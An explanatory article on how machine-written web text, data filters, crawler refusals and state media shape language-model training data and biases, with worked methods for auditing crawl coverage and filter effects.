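AI lets anyone produce pages cheaply, including marketers and propagandists. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated the share of articles that are machine-written in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It took 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and May 2025, and ran them through a commercial detector. An article counted as machine-written if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI. The share reached 39% a year after ChatGPT's release and about 50% in November 2024, then stayed roughly level.

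The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These error rates make it possible to correct the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

A flagged share of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.006), or about 48%. The correction is small, but it assumes that the detector works as well on real websites as it did in the test. It probably misses more of the text that other models wrote or that people edited, which would make the true share higher. On the other hand, Common Crawl lacks many news sites because they block its crawler, so the sample may contain too little professional writing.

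Ahrefs got a much higher figure by counting every page that contained any AI text. In 2025 it checked 900,000 English pages that its crawler had first found that April. About 74% contained some AI text, but its detector classified only 2.5% as entirely machine-written and 26% as entirely human. Most pages were a mixture, so no single percentage can describe how much of the web is machine-written. Both counts also end in spring 2025, so they don't reflect any changes due to newer models.

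Fully machine-written articles seem to make up a smaller share of search results than of everything published. Graphite found that 14% of the articles in Google's results were machine-written, or about 10% after the same correction. Ahrefs looked at 600,000 pages from the top 20 results and found some AI text in 86.5% of them, but only 4.6% were entirely AI-written. The amount of AI text on a page had almost no correlation with its position in the results (0.011).

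These results do not show that Google detects AI writing. Mass-produced pages often come from new sites with few links, and such pages would rank badly whoever wrote them. Google's spam policies also do not target AI writing as such.

### How detectors work and whom they misjudge

Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

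perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the next word, and n is the number of words. If a model gives four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the writer chooses less expected words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.25, the perplexity rises to 6.3. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a detector of this kind treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

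People who write in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which also lower perplexity. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as machine-written, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the false alarm rate fell to about 12%.

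Newer detectors can be far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the commercial detector Pangram caught nearly all of the AI text while keeping false alarms below 0.5%. Accuracy varied widely between detectors and was generally worse on short passages, so a forum comment is harder to judge than a long article.

A platform that deletes posts flagged by its AI-text detector also limits what crawlers can collect. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of posts by native speakers and 10% of posts by people writing in a second language, and each group writes 100,000 posts without AI. The platform would delete 1,000 posts from the first group and 10,000 from the second. A search engine that used the same detector to demote pages would have less effect on what crawlers collect, since they could still find the pages through links.

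Developers can also run a detector on their own data, but other filters may counteract it. DataComp-LM's quality classifier was trained partly on AI-written answers, so it could give higher scores to the style that a detector is supposed to remove.

### Training on model output

Machine-written text can damage a model if it replaces human writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. The models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. One passage that began with medieval architecture ended in a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round.

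Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved how the error grows over n rounds, where E is the error after the first:

| Method | Error after n rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all earlier data | n × E | 10 × E |
| Keep it and add new output | (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E | 1.55 × E |

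With the second method, the error never exceeds about 1.64 × E, however many rounds there are. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly.

The web is closer to the second case because old crawls remain available and people still write new pages. Many developers also deliberately train on AI-written text that they have chosen or checked. A collapse like the one in the first experiment is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep older human writing. Neither experiment used a corpus as large or varied as a web crawl, so it is less clear how much rare knowledge models lose when unlabelled machine text makes up a growing share of each new crawl.

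## Which biases reach the models

A skewed corpus does not always produce a skewed model. A filter can remove a tenth of the pages on a subject without visibly affecting the model if the remaining pages contain the same facts. Developers also train models further after pretraining, which can hide or reverse what a model learned from the web.

The kind of text a filter removes can matter more than the amount. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages about a government policy, half favourable and half critical. A filter that drops 5,000 of them at random leaves the balance roughly unchanged. A filter that drops 4,000 pages, all of them critical, leaves 5,000 favourable pages and 1,000 critical ones, so 83% of the remaining pages are favourable.

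### What would count as evidence

The clearest test is to train two models with the same size, amount of training and later tuning, varying only how their text is selected, and then compare their behaviour. Ideally researchers would train several models on each corpus, because two models trained on identical data still differ a little by chance. Few can afford this, so much of the evidence comes from weaker designs. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

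| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train models from scratch on different selections | The selection changed the model | It is expensive, so the models are small |
| Continue training an existing model on selected text | The text can change a model | The text comes late and in a concentrated dose |
| Apply one training method to two existing sources | The choice of source matters | The sources differ in many ways |
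| Compare existing models with their corpora | Data and behaviour go together | Something else may explain both |
| Test only a model's answers | The model treats subjects unevenly | The cause is a guess |

### Quality and toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, most of them on versions of C4 or the Pile that differed in one respect. Before each test, they finetuned every model on the same examples, so systematic differences in the scores had to come from pretraining.

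The quality filter was a classifier that Google had used for PaLM, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference corpus. The toxicity filter was Perspective. The table shows average scores on question-answering tests, compared with those of a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest setting | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest setting | 46% | +0.7% |
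| Highest-quality pages removed | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity, mildest setting | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest setting | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +1.7% |

The quality filter helped even though it left less text to learn from, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the gain. The toxicity filter also left less text, which may account for some of the losses that followed.

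Models trained on text that passed the quality filter produced more toxic language. The quality filter also lowered scores on questions about books at every setting, by 2.2% to 6.7%. The toxicity filter reduced toxic output but made models worse at recognising toxicity, which a moderation tool must do.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, including OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. It made up only 7% of the text, but removing it lowered question-answering scores by 1.4% and toxic output by about 5%. The pages Reddit users chose therefore had a measurable effect on the model, but the experiment cannot show whether an equal amount of unselected web text would have had the same effect, because nothing replaced the missing pages.

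Newer experiments, including the one in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whose results favoured unfiltered text, have mostly measured accuracy rather than bias. Because small high-quality collections lack variety, Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using them to train filters rather than models.

### Leaving out sites that refuse crawlers

The most direct test of a third-party filter concerns robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first used FineWeb-Edu, the second used the same corpus without the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, and the third also excluded 1,158 news publishers. Excluding the sites that refused crawlers removed 8% of the tokens, as it did for Apertus, and excluding the publishers removed roughly another 4%.

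On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5%, the one without the refusing sites 42.8%, and the one that also lacked the news publishers 42.6%. The second model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% and the first model scored 52.2%. Guessing on that test gives 50%. Without it, the first model would lead by 0.3 points.

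Both differences are negligible, but models of this size do too poorly on some of the tests for a loss to show. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, all three models scored between 20% and 21%. On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without the refusing sites did noticeably worse with facts from tables and lists, and with false statements designed to mislead.

To look for gaps in specialist knowledge, Fan and colleagues started with a model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, without text from sites that refuse crawling. In separate runs, they trained it on another 100 billion tokens, adding back one kind of withheld text in each run.

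| Text added back | News questions | Biomedical research | Health and science claims | School and college science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 61.4% | 44.5% | 90.0% |
| News | 64.6% | 61.2% | 44.7% | 90.2% |
| Medicine | 65.1% | 63.0% | 46.9% | 90.0% |
| Mathematics and science | 65.3% | 61.6% | 45.6% | 90.0% |

Only the medical text clearly improved scores in its own field, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, the medical text made little difference. The loss from refusals might therefore grow as models train longer, but two training lengths are too few to establish a trend.

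News was easier to replace, partly because other sites republish it. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with the *New York Times*. After sites that refused crawlers were removed, 0.267% still did.

Neutral and highly factual news outlets refuse crawlers far more often than partisan ones, so refusals might make a model more partisan or less reliable about politics. The experiment showed only that a model can keep its general test scores after losing these outlets. It did not test for political leaning.

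### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

Governments can shape training text before crawlers collect it. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects, it accepts only government media as sources.

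China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since 2015. An earlier block had reduced contributions even from people outside mainland China, who had fewer readers to write for. By 2019 Baidu Baike, which is censored, had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so a developer who simply wants more Chinese text has a reason to choose Baidu Baike.

The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and were common before large language models. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Yang and Roberts measured how favourably each source treats a word:

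score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

If "election" has an average similarity of 0.3 to words such as "stability" and 0.1 to words such as "chaos", its score is the difference, 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores of related words in each source, then divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, the resulting effect size is small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. Negative numbers in the table mean that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

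| Subject | Compared with words about stability and chaos | Compared with general praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protest and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The results for democracy and the Communist Party hold on both measures. Those for freedom and protest depend on the comparison words. The result for denounced people changes direction, perhaps because Baidu Baike contains so little about them.

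Yang and Roberts then trained classifiers to label headlines as positive or negative, using the same training headlines and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was almost equal, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of classifier. But the Baidu versions rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively and headlines about people the party praises more positively, a difference that a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. For headlines about freedom, the difference was about three times as large with the simplest classifier as with the best one.

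The experiment shows that the choice of source affected the classifiers, but it cannot isolate the effect of censorship. The encyclopedias also differ in size, authors and subjects, and nobody knows what Baidu Baike would contain if its editors could write freely.

### State media in training data

Later work tested large language models directly. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the multilingual corpus CulturaX for five-word sequences from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language ones, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

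The researchers then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, the new version gave a more pro-government answer than the original to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

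This is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers. It does not show how much the matching documents in CulturaX changed any existing model, because developers normally mix them with billions of other pages instead of adding them at the end of training.

For commercial models, the evidence comes from their output. Given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, the models completed it 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. In a blinded comparison of answers about China's leaders or institutions, nine readers rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable than the answer to the English one in 75.3% of cases. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries. The less free a country's press, the more favourable answers in its own language were to its government, compared with answers in English.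 A later audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, published by Good Authority, found the same pattern.

Other causes could contribute. A country with little press freedom may also have fewer websites, or its citizens may write more cautiously. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a developer's home region affects its data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that outsiders can hardly tell these influences apart. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to restrict sensitive content. Those rules could explain some answers from Chinese models, but not the pattern in an American model such as GPT-5.5.

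### The political leaning of open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of corpora that developers had already used, whereas the state media experiment deliberately changed the data. They took large random samples and had two language models classify each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

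| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, for pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb, for Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile, for Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers for Olmo 3's later training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference examples for Olmo 3's later training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests, so the true ratios may be higher. A separate count based on the leanings of news websites found a lean in the same direction in the pretraining data.

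Ceron and colleagues also compared documents and models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For the documents, they calculated:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They asked about each statement 2,160 times, using 72 combinations of wording and instructions. Across seven pairs of a model and its training text, the correlation between the model's stances and those in the text averaged 0.88. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant.

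These correlations rest on only eight issues, and five of the seven pairs involve Olmo 3. The corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate at 0.71 or higher with the other corpus. A high correlation therefore does not show that the model got its views from its own corpus.

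The three corpora were filtered quite differently, including with the Toulouse blocklists for RefinedWeb and Reddit votes for part of the Pile, yet their overall political direction was the same. Filtering seems to have changed the strength of some stances, especially on foreign and economic policy, but not the direction. Since all three corpora draw on Common Crawl, comparing them cannot reveal a bias that comes from the crawl itself.

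### How later training hides or changes a bias

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, a step called instruction tuning, and often add preference training. Both steps teach the model how to respond to recognisable kinds of question. The model may still express an association it learned in pretraining when a question raises the same issue less obviously.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which models showed little open prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. The bias was especially strong in models trained with human feedback. Training after pretraining can also reverse a bias. In another study from the same review, instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants, while base models, which have only been pretrained, showed much weaker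 effects.

Researchers disagree about which training stage most affects a model's political views. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found base models close to neutral and instruction-tuned ones further to the left. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and chat versions of seven models from the United States, France and China. It found that geopolitical bias entered during later training and that the language of the question could amplify it.

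Part of the disagreement may arise because base models are hard to question. They continue text and often fail to answer. A score near zero can mean neutrality or inconsistent answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) could not get "yes" or "no" from base versions of Llama and OLMo without first giving them examples. When the models were given examples, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on their answers to most questions, but it reversed their position on several. Two sizes of Llama 3.1, for instance, switched sides on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

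*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction datasets between OLMo and T5 models to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. The models' patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the instructions used in finetuning.

How much of a model's bias comes from pretraining depends on the type of bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that much of what it calls deep bias came from pretraining and then stayed close to its pretrained level, while what it calls shallow bias grew at every later stage. The total share of biased results rose from 35.8% after instruction tuning to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

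No single percentage describes how much of a bias survives later training, but Longpre and colleagues measured the effect for outdated text. They pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then finetuned each on examples from the same year as the test. Even so, each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. A one-year mismatch in the finetuning examples lowered them by 2.8 points. Finetuning had the larger effect, but it did not erase the effect of pretraining.

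### Dialect, politics, geography and facts

Researchers have good evidence that word lists and some classifiers remove African American English disproportionately, and that models treat speakers of the dialect worse. *Data Caricatures* (2025) extends the question of removal to 16 automated filters. Nobody has yet trained matching models with and without the removed text, so the filters may not be the cause of the worse treatment. Human feedback is a plausible alternative. Adding more text could also bring in more stereotypes of the dialect.

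The evidence that political bias reaches models is strongest for state media, where extra training on such text changed a model's answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in 114 languages from 136 countries, not just China, in pretraining corpora. The evidence linking pretraining data to models' left or right lean is correlational, and later training may explain much of that lean.

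Finished chatbots can still handle propaganda well. In a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). AI summaries above search results did worse. The test concerned false claims, so it might not detect a favourable tone towards a government.

Geographic gaps in model performance are easy to find but hard to trace to a filter. In *ListQA* (2026), models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. They did better on South America than on most other regions, which fits poorly with the idea that scores simply follow the amount of text. The questions may also differ in difficulty between regions. *CARTE* (2026) found that three model families answered questions about the French capital region better than those about other regions. Both papers attribute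 the gaps to training data without measuring it.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counted the names of large cities in a billion-token sample of DataComp-LM's corpus. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.8 with how predictably models improved with scale at simulating people from each region. But places that people often write about differ from others in many ways, and the web itself may contain less about some regions even before filtering.

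*FineVision* (2025) cites a controlled experiment from 2024 on models that learn from images and captions. Keeping only English captions raised scores on tests centred on Western countries but reduced cultural understanding and performance for poorer groups. Language filters could plausibly have the same effect on text models. Later training may reduce some regional favouritism. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models questions that offered no good reason to prefer one region, and their bias scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5. The paper suggests later training as one possible reason for the difference, but it did not test this, and both models are now old.

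How much factual coverage a model loses when sites refuse crawlers depends on whether other pages contain the same information. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the model trained without the refusing sites and 27.3% for the one that also lacked the news publishers. With 1,000 questions, gaps this small could be due to chance. The medical results are more convincing because the improvement appeared on two separate tests.

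If one site refuses crawlers, a model can usually still learn well-known facts from other sites, but it is more likely to miss specialist ones. For example, if only one piano tuner's page gives the dimensions of a rare hammer, a model cannot learn them from a corpus without that page, and the standard tests would not cover them.

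## How to audit a selection someone else made

To audit a selection, researchers follow a group of pages through the pipeline and look for steps that remove a larger share of that group than of other pages. They can do much of this without a developer's help, because Common Crawl and the makers of open corpora publish many of their records. Losses late in the pipeline are the easiest to find, because a page that a filter drops is still in the raw archive, while a page that no crawler fetched leaves hardly any trace.

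### What the crawl records show

For each crawl, Common Crawl publishes a URL index, a table listing the address, host and domain of each captured page. In a September 2026 guide, Common Crawl explains how to search this table over the internet with free software. A researcher can, for example, count the pages from Dutch domains without downloading the archive.

Common Crawl also archives robots.txt files and failed fetches, and its web graph includes sites that it knows only from links. Together these records often show why a page is missing. An auditor looking for the piano tuner's hammer guide could read them like this:

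| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The guide is in the URL index | Common Crawl fetched it, so any loss came later |
| The guide is among the failed fetches | The page had gone, the server failed or someone blocked the crawler |
| There is no record of the guide, and the site's robots.txt excludes CCBot | The site refused |
| There is no record of the guide, but the index has other pages from the site | The crawler did not know the address, or the guide's score was too low that month |
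| The site appears only in the web graph | Common Crawl saw links to the site but fetched nothing from it |
| There is no record of the site | Probably no page in the recent crawls linked to it |

A crawler that obeys robots.txt does not request the pages that the file disallows, so an auditor who counted only failed fetches would miss these exclusions.

One crawl is not enough to call a page missing. If every monthly crawl had an independent 20% chance of including the guide, a single crawl would miss it 80% of the time, but twelve in a row would all miss it only 7% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a page with a low score in May will probably have a low score in June. Twelve crawls in a row will therefore miss a page more often than this calculation predicts.

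Link ranks help an auditor separate the crawler's preferences from other causes of uneven coverage. If Dutch and Canadian sites have similar ranks but very different coverage, the ranking is unlikely to be the reason, and the auditor can check whether sites refused the crawler or had slow servers. The lookup tool in Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) covers only the top 1,000 domains, so an auditor would need the full rank files for a small site such as a piano tuner's.

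### Comparing corpora by address

The next step is to compare the crawl with what developers kept. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides two datasets for this purpose. One has statistics on the domains in 96 Common Crawl snapshots, before any filtering. The other lists the addresses in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX in a single format. With both, researchers can check whether a domain common in the crawl is rare or absent in a corpus.

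A domain can be missing from a corpus for reasons other than being rejected by a filter. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, so it cannot include a site that opened in 2021, and RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia by design. An auditor has to compare each corpus with the crawls it came from and read its documentation before blaming a filter.

This comparison isn't possible for some corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which examines ten corpora, reports that C4 and OSCAR keep each document's URL and crawl date, while OpenWebText keeps neither. Anyone can read the text in OpenWebText, but without the URLs it is hard to work out which websites Reddit's voters favoured.

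Domain counts and token counts can give very different impressions of a filter's effect. For C4, *What's In My Big Data?* lists amounts of text per domain from 26 tokens at the lowest level to 15.7 million at the highest. A filter could remove thousands of tiny sites and barely change the token count, or remove one large site and change it noticeably.

### The retention ratio

To find out where a group loses ground, an auditor can calculate its retention ratio at each stage:

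retention ratio = group's share after the stage / group's share before it

A ratio of 1 means the stage left the group's share unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 means it halved that share. The ratio also equals the percentage of the group's pages that survive divided by the percentage of all pages that survive. Multiplying the ratios for successive stages gives the ratio for the whole pipeline.

In an invented example, an auditor has a list of a million web pages, of which 200,000 belong to small trade businesses.

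| Stage | All pages | Trade pages | Trade share | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | |
| After the crawl | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10% | 0.50 |
| After the language filter | 200,000 | 21,000 | 10.5% | 1.05 |
| After the quality filter | 20,000 | 1,680 | 8.4% | 0.80 |

Over the whole pipeline the ratio is 0.50 × 1.05 × 0.80, or 0.42. The crawl had the largest effect, cutting the group's share by half. The quality filter drops 92% of the trade pages that reach it, but it also drops 90% of all pages, so it reduces the group's share by only a fifth. An auditor who started with the crawled pages would calculate a ratio of 0.84 and attribute nearly all of the reduction to the quality filter.

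According to published figures for C4, its word list removed 42% of the documents most likely to be in African American English and about 8% of all documents. The retention ratio for African American English is therefore 0.58 / 0.92, or 0.63, compared with 1.02 for White-aligned English. *AboutMe* found that a filter that dropped 10% of all pages dropped 33% of home inspectors' pages, which gives a ratio of 0.74.

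Auditors need to say whether they are counting documents or tokens. The table uses Dodge and colleagues' counts for three versions of C4.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English text before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cleaned, without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Finished corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

The cleaning kept 36% of the documents but 14% of the tokens. If a group's pages are unusually long, its ratio could be acceptable in one unit and poor in the other.

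Small samples also cause errors. If an auditor classifies 1,000 random pages by hand and finds that 8.4% are trade pages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.7% to 10.1%. That range is too wide to distinguish the last two stages in the invented example.

The ratio shows where a loss occurs but not why. Trade pages might do badly because the classifier penalizes advertising, or because many of them are very short. Comparing trade pages with other pages of the same length would help tell these explanations apart.

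### Searching the text itself

A list of addresses can miss text that appears somewhere other than its original site. Fan and colleagues' corpus excluded sites that refuse crawlers but still contained long passages from the *New York Times*. An auditor who checked only addresses would have found no *Times* pages and might have concluded that the corpus contained none of the newspaper's reporting.

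Search tools for open corpora solve part of this problem by letting a researcher enter a phrase and get the matching documents or a count of them. *What's In My Big Data?* offers tools for both. For the piano tuner's guide, a distinctive sentence is a better search term than the title, because a site that copied the text may have changed the title.

Text removed from a corpus is often harder to search than the text that was kept. Dodge and colleagues want corpus makers to document where their text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Google had released scripts for rebuilding C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers hosted ready-made versions of the corpus, including the uncleaned one.

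Tracing tools start from a model's answer instead. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace looks for word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's open models and that model's training data. If an answer includes the dimensions of a rare piano hammer, a match may lead to the page where they appeared.

A match does not prove that the model learned the fact from that page, since the same fact may appear elsewhere in the training data in other words. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence that it didn't, because models usually rephrase what they learn. Tracing also requires the complete training data, so it works only for the few models whose developers publish it.

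### Estimating what the crawler missed

All of these tools depend on text that somebody collected. To estimate how much a crawler missed, researchers have borrowed capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

Suppose a biologist catches 200 fish in a lake, tags them and releases them. A week later she catches 150 fish and finds tags on 30 of them. If the tagged fish have mixed evenly with the rest, about a fifth of all the fish in the lake have tags, so the lake holds about 1,000:

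total = first catch × second catch / number caught twice = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

In 1998 Lawrence and Giles used this method to estimate the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. The engines tended to find the same pages, which made the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data in 2004 with a method that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, and got a figure about 2.5 times as high.

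Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, adapted the method to a single archive by comparing its own crawls over time. Their urn model is a simpler form of the one for Common Crawl's domains, with no separate core. If c is the share of reachable pages that each crawl fetches and α is the share that survives for a year, two crawls t years apart should have this much in common:

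overlap = c × α^t

If a crawler could make two independent crawls at the same moment, the time between them, t, would be zero and their overlap would equal the coverage, c. An archive has only one crawl for each date, so the researchers measure the overlap between crawls separated by different lengths of time and extend the trend back to t = 0.

They tested this on the German Academic Web, a set of 15 crawls made between December 2013 and December 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites and stopped after roughly 100 million records. The fitted values were 0.46 for c and 0.73 for α. With these values, crawls one year apart share 34% of their addresses and crawls two years apart share 25%. Dividing the one-year figure by 0.73 corrects for the addresses lost during the year and gives the coverage, 46%.

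At that rate, the crawler could reach about 217 million addresses and fetched fewer than half of them in any one crawl. Under the model, with two crawls a year, about 15% of addresses would disappear before the crawler ever fetched them.

These figures depend on the number of reachable pages staying roughly constant and on every page having an equal chance of selection. The method identifies pages by address, so a page whose text has completely changed still counts as the same page. The trend fits the data closely, which supports the idea of steady turnover but does not confirm that the crawler selects pages evenly.

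### How unequal visibility biases the estimate

Crawlers find well-linked pages more easily than others, which makes the overlap between crawls too large. If half of 1,000 pages are easy to find and half are hard, two crawls made at the same moment will, on average, share more pages than they would if the crawler selected pages evenly.

| | Easy to find | Hard to find | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
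| Pages | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of capture in each crawl | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Captured in one crawl | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Captured in both crawls | 320 | 5 | 325 |

The true coverage is 45%, but the overlap is 325 / 450, so the method puts it at 72%. More generally:

estimated coverage = average chance of capture + variance of the chances / average chance

The variance measures how much the chances differ between pages. If all pages have the same chance, the variance is zero and the estimate is correct. The more the chances differ, the more the method overstates the coverage.

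Pages that the crawler can never reach do not affect the estimate. If the example had another 1,000 pages with no incoming links, the true coverage would fall to 22.5%, but the estimate would still be 72%.

Paris and colleagues accept that real crawls are uneven, and propose measuring the crawler's bias by how far each pair of crawls departs from the fitted trend. This can reveal a bias that affects some pairs more than others. But a bias that increases every overlap by the same factor moves the whole trend line up and raises the coverage estimate with it. The 46% estimate for the German Academic Web is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

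Applying the method to individual pages in Common Crawl would be even harder because Common Crawl lowers the scores of pages it has just fetched, which reduces the overlap between crawls, but favors central sites, which increases it. Paris and colleagues partly addressed this problem by dividing Common Crawl's domains into a stable core and a changing shell, but their coverage figure of about 0.78 is still not a share of the whole web.

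### Lists from outside the crawl

The other way to look for missing pages is to check how much of a list compiled without the crawler the crawler collected. The result depends heavily on the list. In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) sampled addresses from a web directory, a bookmarking site, a link-shortening service and search engines, and looked for them in public web archives. Between 35% and 90% of the addresses had at least one archived copy, depending on the sample.

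Browser traffic is a more recent alternative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's list of the million most visited sites in Chrome reflects what people read more accurately than a list of links can. It can include popular sites that few other sites link to, such as the local bus timetable that Common Crawl might overlook. But it leaves out sites with few visitors and undercounts people who use other browsers or read mostly in apps. It also ranks sites rather than pages, so it cannot show which parts of a large site are missing.

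A specialist register may work better for a particular group. An auditor could collect members' websites from a piano technicians' association and a dentists' association, then compare the share of each that appears in a year of crawls. This would still miss piano technicians who never joined. If the technicians also had a lower share than the dentists on a second list with different weaknesses, such as a business directory, the gap would be more convincing.

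Researchers can also search a crawl for known names instead of known addresses. An earlier study of the German Academic Web did this with names from a reference database. The result shows how well the crawl covers the kind of person or thing named. But a crawl could mention every professor at a university and still lack most of the university's pages.

### What outsiders cannot check

Google and Microsoft keep their page scores private. Researchers can see where a page ranks in search results, but its rank also depends on the search terms and often on the searcher's location. A US court ordered Google to share spam scores with competitors, but this will not help most researchers because the competitors that receive them cannot publish them without permission.

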